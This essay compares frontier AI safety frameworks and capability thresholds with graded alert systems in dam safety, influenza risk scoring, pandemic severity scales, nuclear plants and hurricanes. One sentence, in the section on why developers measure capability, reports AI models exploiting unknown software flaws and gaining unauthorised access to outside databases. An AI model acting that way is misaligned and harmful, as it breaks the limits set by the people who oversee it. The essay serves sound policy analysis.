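# Measuring Dangerous AI Capabilities in Advance to Set Graduated Response Levels

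## What it means to tie responses to measured capability

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous skills, usually before release. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, these companies are most often concerned about models that carry out cyberattacks, do AI research well enough to speed up AI development, or help someone make a biological weapon. Several companies have also published a safety framework, a document that sets out in advance which levels of skill the company regards as dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do when a model reaches one. The responses range from guarding the model's files against theft to halting its development.

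People who run dams and hospitals have long decided in advance what they will do when an instrument reaches a given reading, so that they don't have to debate it during an emergency. AI developers have a harder job in one respect, because the worst harms their frameworks describe have not happened and so there is no record of them to calibrate measurements against.

### Hazard, exposure, severity and risk

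If a dam stands above a town, the hazard, meaning the thing able to cause harm, is the water behind the dam. Exposure is whatever the water can reach, which here means the houses, road and power station in the valley. Severity is how much harm a dam failure would cause, measured in deaths, injuries or money. Risk combines severity with the probability of a failure in a given year.

Different people measure these quantities with different tools. Surveyors measure the reservoir's volume, and gauges in the wall record seepage. To measure exposure, the town needs a flood map and a census. Estimating severity requires both, plus the speed of the water and the length of warning people would get. The probability of failure comes from inspections and the record of similar dams. Some of these quantities can change while others stay the same. If a builder puts two hundred houses on the flood plain,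 exposure and severity rise while the wall stays as sound as before. If the town installs sirens, severity falls even though the reservoir is unchanged.

Multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity loses information. A dam with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, above a town where 1,000 people would die, gives an expected 0.1 deaths a year. So does a dam with a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year above a hamlet where ten would die, but a sensible official would prepare for the two differently.

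With an AI model, the hazard is the model together with its dangerous skill. Exposure covers both the would-be attackers who can get hold of the model and the people and computer systems an attack could reach. A model that anyone can download has more potential misusers than the same model behind a monitored service, though its skill is identical. Severity depends on what attackers do with the model and on factors outside it, such as vaccine stocks or how quickly companies repair their software.

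### The four parts of a graded system

Any graded system needs a measurement, cut-off points, a response assigned to each cut-off, and someone with the authority to declare a level. At the dam, these are a water gauge, the marks painted on it, written instructions to open the spillway at one mark and evacuate the valley at another, and the engineer on duty.

In a safety framework, the measurement is a test of the model, or more often a battery of tests. The cut-off is a capability threshold, a described level of skill that calls for a stated response once a model reaches it. The response level is the set of safeguards or actions that the developer has attached to the threshold. Some systems add an alert threshold, a test result set below the capability threshold to leave time to respond. In the dam example, if clearing the valley takes six hours and a flood can raise the water by ten centimetres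 an hour, the alert mark must be at least sixty centimetres below the level at which the valley has to be empty. For AI, the gap depends on how fast capability grows and how long new safeguards take to build, neither of which can be measured directly.

Not every published framework has all four parts. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks it compared, and conditions for halting development in eight. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers change these documents, therefore slightly overstates the case when it describes thresholds, tests and consequences as common to all of them. The response can be missing even where the thresholds exist. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine AI companies, found no procedure at xAI that connected crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

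Outsiders find it hardest to see who has the authority to decide. This matters less at the dam, since two engineers will read the same gauge alike. Testing an AI model takes more judgement, and the wording of the frameworks leaves companies further room for interpretation. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) judged the commitments in twelve frameworks so vague that a reader could hardly predict a company's decisions or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. In most cases the company that built the model also declares its level. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind can stop a release independently of the executives, and it urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group.

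American legislators have proposed moving that authority to the federal government. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress as of December 2026, one of them still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. One of the three, the MONITOR Act, would also require approval before any advanced model is released.

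### Rating a danger before, during and after an event

A word like "severe" means different things depending on when someone applies it. Before a dam fails, an engineer can measure the hazard and the exposure but can only forecast severity. During the flood, officials have to act on actual readings that are incomplete and out of date within the hour. People can measure severity in the ordinary sense only afterwards, when they count the dead and add up the cost of repairs.

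Ratings made before a danger appears rely on leading indicators, which change in advance of it. Lagging indicators, which change only once the danger is present, are usually more accurate but can't help prevent the first disaster.

Safety frameworks belong mainly to the first kind of rating. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Inconclusive test results, rather than an attack, prompted those safeguards. Incident reports, which now go to the state under California's law on advanced AI, belong to the later stages. They can correct a rating that a developer made in advance, but only after something has gone wrong.

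### Why developers measure capability

The case for acting on test results begins with what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) applies the same reasoning to California's law, which is partly meant to generate the missing evidence. It reports that in the year after the law passed, AI models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The harm from cyberattacks is therefore no longer hypothetical. But these incidents fall well short of the catastrophes for which developers write thresholds, and the number of small break-ins is a poor guide to how often very large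 ones will happen.

Developers could in principle set a risk threshold instead, which limits the probability of a harm of a given severity. Aviation regulators do this by setting an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, points out in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that they can do so because they have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail. The Forum grants that risk thresholds have the most direct link to what society cares about, but considers them hard to apply to AI for now because there is no historical record, the failures may be of new kinds, and the outcome depends on how people and institutions use the model.

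A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a catastrophe has the same probability *p* every year, independently of other years. The chance of four quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)⁴, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 53%. Four years without a catastrophe, roughly as long as chatbots have been in mass use, therefore cannot rule out a yearly probability of one in two at the usual 95% standard. This is no reason to think the probability is anywhere near that high, but we cannot tell from the record alone. With many trials, the upper bound on *p* is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so three million flight hours without a failure would lower it to about one in a million per hour, and airlines easily fly that many. The calculation also assumes that *p* is constant, which is not true for AI because each generation of models differs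 from the one that produced the record.

A compute threshold, at the other extreme, is a limit on the computing power a developer uses to train a model. It is easy to measure but a weak stand-in for danger. Better algorithms can yield a dangerous model from less computing power than people expected, and a cut-off on size will miss small harmful models while including large harmless ones. The Frontier Model Forum would use it only as a first filter.

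Developers can test for capability before release, which they cannot do with harm, and capability is more closely tied to the hazard than computing power is. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes capability levels as a proxy for risk. The developer presumes that above a certain level, without protective measures, the risk is unacceptable. The test does not show whether that presumption is right for a given skill.

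### If-then commitments and the first frameworks

A company's central promise in a safety framework is that if a model can do a certain thing, the company will have certain safeguards in place, or hold the model back until they are ready. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, described such promises in 2024 as "if-then commitments". People who disagree about when a danger will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still agree on what to do if it does, because those who think it is decades away give up little by committing.

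METR says it introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September of that year. It arranged its safeguards in AI Safety Levels, which it modelled loosely on laboratory biosafety levels. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, when, according to Pistillo, GPT-4 was the newest publicly available model. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

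That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories agreed to assess the risks of their models, define thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable without mitigation, and publish a framework covering these points before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Seventeen Chinese developers made similar voluntary promises in 2024.

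Part of this has since become law. California requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capability, at least one of which the model must not yet have reached.

Zhu's September 2026 count, the newest, lists twelve developers that published frameworks after Seoul: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's survey of December 2025 also found twelve. Several developers of strong models remain outside the system entirely. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the French developer Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, among the signatories without a framework. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework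 at Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, and it called on Mistral to publish a full one.

The documents also change often. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's policy in under three years. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their promises to pause.

### What a capability test leaves open

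The Frontier Model Forum concedes that capability thresholds on their own may miss how people will use a system after release. A rough formula makes the gap visible. For harm through misuse, the extra harm that a model causes in a year is about

*N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *S*,

where *N* is the number of attempts, *p*₀ is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the means attackers already had, *p*₁ is the chance with the model's help, and *S* is the harm from one success. The difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ is one way to express uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it.

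Suppose the model raises an attack's chance of success from 1% to 3%. With fifty attempts a year, that means one additional successful attack a year on average. If restrictions on access cut the attempts to five, it means one every ten years. The test result is the same in both cases, because a capability test gives evidence about uplift but almost none about *N*. It gives partial evidence about *S*. A test can show whether a model helps with a known poison or with a new and transmissible virus, which makes an enormous difference to the possible toll, but not how far an outbreak would spread or how well a health service would cope. It remains unclear how much a developer can learn about *S* from a capability test before anyone has come to harm.

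## How public health grades a danger before and during an outbreak

Influenza specialists regularly estimate how bad a pandemic would be before the virus that might cause it has spread among people. New strains of influenza A turn up in poultry, pigs and cattle. A few infect farm workers, and very few of those then spread from person to person. A vaccine takes months to make, so health officials must choose which strains to prepare for while evidence is still limited. In 2010 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, began developing a scoring method to help with that choice. This method is the closest counterpart in public health to testing an AI model for dangerous skills before release.

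### Scoring a virus before it spreads

CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool* gives an animal virus two scores between 1 and 10. The emergence score rates the risk that the virus will become able to spread from person to person and keep spreading. The impact score rates the harm it would do if that happened, including deaths, hospital admissions, missed work and strain on public services. The scores correspond to probability and severity, but they are not in units that can be multiplied.

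Experts calculate both scores from the same ten criteria. Four concern the virus: its genetic markers, whether it attaches more readily to bird or human cells, how well it spreads between laboratory animals (usually ferrets), and whether existing drugs work against it. Three concern people's defences and the illness: existing immunity, the severity of disease, and how closely the virus resembles strains covered by current or stockpiled vaccines. The other three are how often it has infected people, which animals it infects, and how widely it has spread among them.

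Experts score each criterion using written definitions of low, moderate and high risk. *Development of Framework for Assessing Influenza Virus Pandemic Risk* (Trock, Burke and Cox, 2015) gives the definitions for drug treatment. A virus scores 1 to 3 if it shows no meaningful resistance to any approved drug, 4 to 7 if it resists only the older class of drugs, and 8 to 10 if it resists at least one drug in the newer class. Specialists score only the criteria in their own field. CDC averages their scores for each criterion, multiplies each average by a weight, and adds up the ten results.

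The weights come from a ranking. In 2011 CDC convened a panel of specialists, who ranked the criteria by importance, separately for each question. With *K* criteria, the one in place *k* gets the weight

*W*ₖ = (1/*K*) × (1/*k* + 1/(*k*+1) + … + 1/*K*).

For ten criteria, this gives the top one a weight of 0.2929 and the last a weight of 0.01. Of the 29 specialists, 27 called human infections "most important" for emergence, and 24 thought disease severity and drug treatment irrelevant to it, but severity ranked first for impact. The weights therefore reflect expert opinion. There have been only a handful of pandemics since 1900, too few to fit the weights to with any confidence.

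CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT)* (2017) uses the sum to score A/Hong Kong/125/2017, an H7N9 bird flu strain from a family of viruses that had been infecting people in China since 2013. CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT)* (2024) scores A/Texas/37/2024, an H5N1 strain that came from a dairy worker during the outbreak in American cattle.

| Criterion | Weight for emergence | Weight for impact | H7N9, 2017 | H5N1, 2024 |
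|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human infections | 0.2929 | 0.1429 | 6.50 | 4.75 |
| Transmission in laboratory animals | 0.1929 | 0.0336 | 5.30 | 7.00 |
| Attachment to human cells | 0.1429 | 0.0646 | 6.50 | 3.00 |
| Population immunity | 0.1096 | 0.1929 | 8.75 | 9.14 |
| Infections in animals | 0.0846 | 0.0100 | 6.40 | 7.00 |
| Genetic markers | 0.0646 | 0.0479 | 7.70 | 6.50 |
| Similarity to vaccine strains | 0.0479 | 0.0846 | 5.25 | 4.71 |
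| Distribution in animals | 0.0336 | 0.0211 | 5.40 | 6.17 |
| Disease severity | 0.0211 | 0.2929 | 8.75 | 6.71 |
| Drug treatment | 0.0100 | 0.1096 | 6.50 | 3.40 |
| **Emergence score** | | | **6.54** | **5.79** |
| **Impact score** | | | **7.48** | **6.12** |

The H5N1 strain passed between ferrets more easily than H7N9, reaching four of six animals through the air, but H7N9 scored higher for emergence because it had infected more people and attached somewhat better to human cells. Severity of illness accounted for the largest part of H7N9's lead on impact, a little under half, as the virus killed about 40% of patients hospitalised with it. The newest H5N1 scores are slightly lower than the 2024 ones. In May 2025, CDC gave a California strain 5.59 for emergence and 5.91 for impact, and a Washington State strain 5.21 and 6.0, according to *CDC review of two more US H5N1 viruses similar to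 earlier assessments*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

CDC calls all of these H5N1 strains "moderate", a band that now runs from 4.0 to 7.9. The label does little to distinguish between viruses, and it also depends on where CDC sets the limits of each band. In 2015 the moderate band ended at 7 and the high band began at 8, so in 2017 CDC described an impact score of 7.5 as between moderate and high, but that score would be moderate today.

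### What the scores are for

CDC uses the scores to decide which vaccines to develop, where to look for new cases and which missing experiments to fund, but no score triggers a fixed response. In 2014 it scored ten groups of H5N1 viruses to help the US health department choose an addition to its vaccine stockpile. The department picked a group that had not scored highest, because officials also had to consider production deadlines and existing contracts.

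CDC also rates present danger separately from the scores. It scored the Texas strain as moderate but described the immediate risk to the general public as low. CDC's *Risk to People in the United States from Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2025) rates present danger by exposure, as low for most Americans but moderate to high for people in contact with animals that may be infected.

The agency says repeatedly that the tool cannot predict the next pandemic. Experts don't know every change a virus needs to spread among people, and they can only score viruses that someone has found. The virus behind the 2009 pandemic came from pigs, and nobody had isolated its immediate ancestor before people began falling ill. A single outcome also can't show whether a score was right. H7N9 infected 759 people and killed 281 of them between October 2016 and August 2017. China then began vaccinating poultry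 against it, and human cases fell to almost none. The lack of a pandemic doesn't show that an emergence score of 6.5 was wrong, because nobody has said what probability 6.5 stands for.

The scores do respond to evidence, and the first H7N9 assessment shows how much can depend on a missing test. In April 2013 no results from ferret experiments were available, and transmission in animals carries 19% of the emergence score. With the lowest possible value, 1, in the gap, the total was 5.2. With a value of 10 it was 7.0. A month later preliminary results came in, the experts gave that criterion a 7, and the total rose to 6.2. The impact score barely changed, since the same criterion carries only 3% of it. (The text of Trock and colleagues puts the April impact score near 6, but the individual scores in their table add up to 7.1, against 7.0 in May.)

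New evidence can also lower a score while cases are rising. A pig virus called H3N2v infected 12 Americans in 2011 and 309 in 2012. A score based only on case counts would have risen, but CDC's experts cut the virus's emergence score from 6.5 to 6.1 and its impact score from 5.4 to 4.5 because blood tests had shown that many adults already had antibodies against it.

Each expert also gives the range of scores they would accept from a colleague and rates their confidence in the data. For the Texas strain, average confidence was 2.26, and answers ranged from 0 to 4. Trock and colleagues warn that a numerical score "may create a sense of precision that is unfounded".

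### Rating severity once people are ill

Once an outbreak begins, officials can count the sick and the dead, and in 2007 the US government based a graded response on that count. The *Interim Pre-pandemic Planning Guidance*, which CDC developed with other federal agencies, introduced the Pandemic Severity Index, with five categories defined by the case fatality ratio, the share of clinically ill people who die. The categories resembled those for hurricanes, and each had a set of measures attached. The projected deaths follow from the ratio and an assumption that 30% of Americans, or about 90 million people, would fall ill. CIDRAP's *HHS ties pandemic mitigation advice to severity* lists the range for each category.

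| Category | Case fatality ratio | Deaths if 90 million fall ill | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.1% | Under 90,000 | Sick people isolate voluntarily |
| 2 | 0.1% to 0.5% | 90,000 to 450,000 | As above; communities consider closing schools for up to 4 weeks |
| 3 | 0.5% to 1% | 450,000 to 900,000 | As for Category 2 |
| 4 | 1% to 2% | 900,000 to 1.8 million | All measures, with schools closed for up to 12 weeks |
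| 5 | 2% or more | 1.8 million or more | As for Category 4 |

CDC officials placed the 1957 and 1968 pandemics in Category 2 and the 1918 pandemic in Category 5. The category determined what a community should do. The community was to start once its state or region had a laboratory-confirmed cluster and evidence that the virus was passing between households.

Two years later a new H1N1 virus appeared in Mexico and the United States. In May 2009 Christophe Fraser and colleagues estimated in *Science* that about 0.4% of the Mexican cases had died, with a plausible range of 0.3% to 1.8%. The central estimate falls in Category 2, but the range extends into Category 4. By 11 June, WHO had counted 28,774 confirmed cases worldwide and 144 deaths, a fatality ratio of 0.5%, which is the boundary between Categories 2 and 3.

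Later estimates were much lower. At the end of the year, Anne Presanis and colleagues used American data to estimate that about 0.05% of people with symptoms died, or less than 0.01% when they counted mild cases differently. CDC eventually estimated 60.8 million American cases and 12,469 deaths, a ratio of 0.02%. All three estimates fall in Category 1. Over the pandemic, the index's recommendations would have moved from a range that included twelve-week school closures to advice that sick people stay at home.

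CDC had already faced the problem in the first weeks. On 1 May it advised schools with a confirmed case to close for up to 14 days. It withdrew the advice on 5 May as evidence of milder illness came in.

The early figures were too high mainly because testing missed many mild cases. Suppose 100,000 people are ill and 40 of them die, a true ratio of 0.04%. If laboratories confirm 5,000 of the cases, mostly in hospitals, and those include 30 of the deaths, the measured ratio is 0.6%, which puts the outbreak in Category 3 instead of Category 1. CDC's *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (2017) explain that people with mild illness often don't see a doctor, so severe cases are more likely to be recorded.

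Early estimates can also be too low, because people die some time after they fall ill. If cases double every week and deaths come two weeks after the first symptoms, dividing today's deaths by today's cases gives a quarter of the true ratio. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, this crude ratio rose from about 4% in early April to near 10% by the end. To interpret an early estimate, an official therefore needs to know which of the two errors is larger, which depends on testing practices and how fast the epidemic is growing.

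### Phases that measured only spread

In 2009, WHO used a separate six-phase scale, which did not measure how ill people became. The first three phases described animal viruses that infected people rarely or not at all. Phase 4 meant a virus could spread from person to person well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community. Phase 5 required such outbreaks in two countries of one WHO region, and phase 6 required another outbreak in a different region.

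WHO moved to phase 4 on 27 April and to phase 5 two days later. In May several governments, including those of Britain and Japan, urged it to consider severity before raising the phase again. On 11 June Margaret Chan, then its director-general, declared phase 6 and in the same statement described the pandemic as moderate in severity. Both descriptions were correct under the definitions, because the phases were based on geographic spread. But several European governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic, so the declaration committed them to buying vaccines even though most patients recovered at home.

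Critics later accused WHO of exaggerating the danger to the benefit of drug companies. The *BMJ* and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe published critical reports in June 2010. WHO had weakened its position in May 2009 by removing a passage from a web page that described pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths.

In 2011, a review committee chaired by the physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions. But it faulted WHO for lacking a consistent and understandable measure of severity, called the phases needlessly complex, and recommended simpler phases with a separate assessment of severity. It also concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic. In 2013, WHO replaced the six phases with four broader ones and told countries to base their actions on their own risk assessments.

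### Separating spread from severity

CDC replaced its Pandemic Severity Index with the Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework, which Carrie Reed and colleagues set out in 2013 in *Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics*. The framework plots an outbreak on two axes, transmissibility and clinical severity. Transmissibility draws on measures such as the share of household members who catch the disease from the first case. Clinical severity combines the fatality ratio with measures such as the share of cases that need hospital care. If one measure is missing or distorted early on, officials can still use the rest.

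The framework also uses finer scales as data arrive. In the first weeks, officials decide only whether transmissibility and severity are each in the lower or upper half of the range. Later they rate transmissibility on a five-point scale and severity on a seven-point scale. The Pandemic Severity Index had required officials to choose one of five narrow bands, even though the 2009 estimate was uncertain enough to span three of them.

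The 1918 pandemic ranks near the top of both scales, while the 2009 pandemic ranks in the middle for transmissibility and close to the bottom for severity. In 1918, about 30% of Americans fell ill and some 675,000 died out of a population of 103 million. In 2009, about 20% fell ill and 12,469 died out of 307 million. The death rate per person was roughly 160 times higher in 1918. Wider spread accounts for a factor of 1.5, and the higher share of sick people who died accounts for the remaining factor of about 107. A scale that measured only spread would give both pandemics its top rating.

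In other outbreaks, transmissibility has been the deciding factor. The Omicron variant of Covid-19 was less likely than Delta to kill an infected person, but it infected so many more people that at its peak in early 2022 it killed more Americans each day than Delta had the previous autumn. *Early Characterization of the Severity and Transmissibility of Pandemic Influenza* (Riley, Ben-Nun and colleagues, 2015) holds that the key decisions about intervention depend on both severity and transmissibility.

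WHO's later scheme, the Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment, has a third indicator for the burden on health services. *Implementing the World Health Organization Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment framework* (Pung and Lee, 2019) describes how Singapore applied the scheme with weekly data from eight hospitals, fifty clinics and the national laboratory. For transmissibility and seriousness of disease, the paper sets alert thresholds at the 70th and 90th percentiles of the previous two years. Percentiles make thresholds easy to set without deciding how many deaths are too many, but the resulting alerts measure how unusual a week is. If the past two years were bad, the same number of patients produces a lower alert.

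### Acting on severity that did not come

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of swine influenza, and tests showed that the virus had infected about 230 others at the base. Specialists thought it might be related to the 1918 pandemic virus. The CDC's director, David Sencer, recommended vaccinating the whole country, and President Ford announced the programme on 24 March. Vaccination began on 1 October, after eight months without an outbreak outside Fort Dix.

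More than 40 million Americans received the vaccine in ten weeks. Doctors then reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among those vaccinated. The additional risk was about one case per 100,000 vaccinations, which would have been easy to accept during a severe pandemic. Without a pandemic, the vaccine had no benefit to justify that risk, and the government suspended the programme on 16 December.

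Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who would later lead the WHO review, studied the episode for the US health secretary. They accepted that the government should prepare for a pandemic. The virus at Fort Dix had spread from person to person, most people under fifty had no immunity to it, and a vaccine took months to make. They criticised officials for treating two decisions as one. The government had to order the vaccine in the spring to have any by the winter, but it could have waited for evidence of further spread before deciding whether to inject people. Russell Alexander, one of CDC's advisers, had favoured stockpiling. Nobody wrote down what evidence would justify moving from stockpiling to injections, or how long the virus had to go without spreading before officials should doubt their original fear.

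The Fort Dix virus could arguably have scored high for emergence on the measures CDC uses today. Its impact was a guess based on its resemblance to the 1918 virus. The public case for the vaccination programme confused the virus's likelihood of emerging with its potential impact.

### Alert levels and restrictions during Covid-19

Britain introduced a five-level Covid-19 alert scale in May 2020. Prime Minister Boris Johnson said the level would depend mainly on the virus's reproduction number and the number of cases. In its recovery plan, the government linked each level to a policy on restrictions. It would keep the existing restrictions at level 4 and could gradually relax them at level 3.

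England began easing restrictions before the alert level fell. It reopened schools to some year groups and allowed six people to meet outdoors on 1 June, and reopened non-essential shops on 15 June, while the alert level remained at 4 until 19 June. In September the four chief medical officers raised the level to 4 again and kept it there until 4 January 2021. During those months England made pubs close at 10 p.m., divided the country into three tiers of restrictions, locked down for four weeks, then returned to the tiers and added a fourth. Because the rules changed while the level stayed the same, a resident could not tell from the level alone whether it was legal to visit a friend.

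One reason is that the scale covered the whole United Kingdom, while the governments of England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each set their own rules. Ministers also had to consider schools, jobs and public patience, which the scale did not measure. Vaccination later changed how many people a given number of infections put in hospital.

New Zealand tied its restrictions firmly to four alert levels, but the levels were tied less firmly to the evidence. The published description of level 4 referred to widespread outbreaks and intensive transmission. On 17 August 2021 the government put the entire country at level 4 after a single confirmed community case, because it expected the Delta variant to spread before testing could find it. That may well have been the right decision, but it relied on a forecast, and the written criteria mostly described spread that had already happened. The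 government also found the steps between levels too large. It created a "level 2.5" for Auckland in August 2020 and divided level 3 into stages in October 2021.

### A new top tier in international law

The International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs how countries report and respond to outbreaks, for years allowed WHO's director-general to make only one kind of declaration, a public health emergency of international concern. In January 2020 the committee that advises on these declarations was divided over Covid-19 and suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. The director-general declared an emergency a week later, on 30 January. Many governments took stronger action only after 11 March, when he called the outbreak a pandemic, a word that then had no legal force in the regulations.

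Member states amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most of them in September 2025. They added a level above the emergency, the "pandemic emergency", instead of the level below it that the committee had suggested. A pandemic emergency must come from a communicable disease that has done, or is at high risk of doing, each of three things: spreading widely in several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. The situation must also require faster and more coordinated international action.

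The definition fixes the problem of 2009 because wide spread alone is no longer enough. The words "at high risk" let the director-general act on a forecast, which the old phase 6 did not. The conditions have no numerical thresholds, so the director-general must still use judgement, advised by a committee of experts. In the regulations themselves, the new tier mostly calls for closer cooperation. The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, would add a more concrete step by having participating manufacturers make a share of their vaccines available to WHO during a pandemic emergency. That step depends on an annex that countries still had to negotiate when they adopted the agreement.

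### What carries over to dangers without a record

In 2009, officials misjudged the pandemic's severity even though they had thousands of patients to count. A company testing whether an AI model could help with a biological weapon has no patients, so its task is closer to that of CDC's influenza panel. The panel scores emergence and impact separately, which is worth copying. If a developer gives a model a single level for biological danger, a reader can't tell whether it reflects how many people the model could help or how much damage each of them could do.

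Assessors need a rule for missing evidence. When CDC lacked the ferret results in 2013, it calculated the total three times, using a low, a moderate and a high value for the missing score, and explained the resulting range to decision-makers. The AI companies that added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out a danger in effect used the high value. Assuming the worst is safer when the harm could be very large, but it makes false alarms more likely, and these can do damage if nobody has said what would end them, as happened with swine flu in 1976. A developer can also report a range, as CDC did, by giving the ratings that the best and worst results of the missing test would produce. If both ratings require the same safeguards, the developer can apply them without waiting for the test.

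Neustadt and Fineberg's distinction also applies when the two outcomes lead to different safeguards. Like a vaccine stockpile, some safeguards take months to prepare and cost little to abandon, so a developer can begin them on weak evidence. Measures that are costly or hard to undo can wait for stronger evidence, if someone has specified that evidence beforehand and there is time to collect it. There is usually an interval between the first human cases of influenza and a pandemic, but a developer that releases a model's files for anyone to download has no such interval because it cannot take them back.

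## How other fields tie alert levels to measurements

Outside medicine, graded alert systems cover reactor accidents, hurricanes, asteroids, famines, terrorism and work with dangerous germs. They differ in what and when they measure, who declares a level and which response follows. Several have failed on one of these points, usually in a way their designers could have foreseen.

### Nuclear plants

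American nuclear plants use four emergency classes, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines by the state of the plant and the radiation that could reach people outside it. The limits in the table are federal guides for evacuating or sheltering people who might receive 1 to 5 rem over four days. The NRC's *Emergency Classification* also gives the purpose of each class.

| Class | State of the plant | Expected radiation off site | What the declaration starts |
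|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may be declining | None that requires action | Staff prepare and handle the event by a set procedure |
| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or could | Far below the limits | Emergency staff stand by; outside authorities receive current information |
| Site area emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed or probably will | Below the limits beyond the site boundary | Emergency centres open, monitoring teams go out, evacuation staff report for duty |
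| General emergency | Substantial core damage has happened or is close, or staff have lost physical control of the plant | Above the limits beyond the site | Protective actions for the public that planners chose beforehand |

A word like "substantial" is hard to apply during an emergency, so each plant has emergency action levels, which are instrument readings or plant conditions that require a declaration. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, publishes a generic set that the NRC has endorsed, and each plant fills in its own values. If an operating reactor loses all outside power to its emergency circuits for 15 minutes, the operator declares an unusual event. If the plant's own generators have also failed and it has no alternating current for 15 minutes, the operator declares a site area emergency. This becomes a general emergency if the outage is likely to last longer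 than the plant can withstand.

Some action levels are single readings. *Report of Change and Summary of 50.54(q) Analyses*, from Cooper Nuclear Station in Nebraska, lists one of more than 240 rem an hour on the radiation monitor in the drywell, the steel vessel around the reactor. Two hours at that rate would often kill a person without treatment. This reading indicates that radioactive coolant has escaped into the drywell, so staff must declare at least an alert. They then check the three barriers between the fuel and the public, which are the fuel's metal cladding, the cooling system and the containment. If two are lost or threatened, staff declare a site area emergency. If two are lost and the third is lost or threatened, they declare a general emergency.

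Under NRC rules, the company that runs the plant makes the declaration, as most AI developers do for their own models. But a plant operator works from action levels that a regulator has reviewed, and must declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the indications becoming available. The operator also can't change the levels without telling the NRC. The Cooper plant had added the abbreviation for a loss-of-coolant accident to its drywell entry, to make clear that the reading counted on its own. When it removed the abbreviation, it filed a report with the NRC.

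Much of this system dates from after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Operators there declared a site emergency almost three hours after the accident began. A valve had stuck open and was draining coolant, but a lamp on the control panel suggested it was closed. The lamp showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Behrens and Özcan observe in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that high-risk industries often introduced thresholds only after an accident had harmed the public. They cite American dams, for which federal safety rules followed a series of failures in the 1970s.

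### Hurricanes

The Saffir-Simpson scale sorts hurricanes into five categories by their highest sustained wind speed. Category 1 begins at 74 miles an hour and Category 5 at 157. Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center assign the category and update it as aircraft and satellites supply new data. Local officials decide whether to order an evacuation, and no category requires a specific response.

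Hurricane categories are based on wind speed, which can be measured precisely, but wind isn't the main cause of hurricane deaths. Hurricane Ike hit Galveston, Texas, on 13 September 2008 with winds of about 110 miles an hour, at the top of Category 2, and pushed 15 to 20 feet of sea water onto the coast. Hurricane Charley hit Florida in 2004 as a Category 4 storm with a surge of only 6 to 7 feet. The scale at that time also listed a typical surge for each category, 6 to 8 feet for Category 2 and 13 to 18 feet for Category 4. Based on surge alone, Ike would have been roughly a Category 4 storm and Charley a Category 2.

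Surge depends on a storm's size, speed and air pressure, and on the depth of the sea and the shape of the coast. Hurricane Ike was so large that, at one point over the Gulf of Mexico, its hurricane-force winds reached 100 nautical miles from the centre. Berg (2009), in *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Ike*, notes that its central air pressure would normally accompany Category 4 winds of 115 knots. Water began to rise quickly about a day before landfall and cut the escape routes from the Bolivar Peninsula well before strong winds arrived. Of the 21 people whom Ike killed directly in Texas, Louisiana and Arkansas, 13 died in the two counties with the worst surge.

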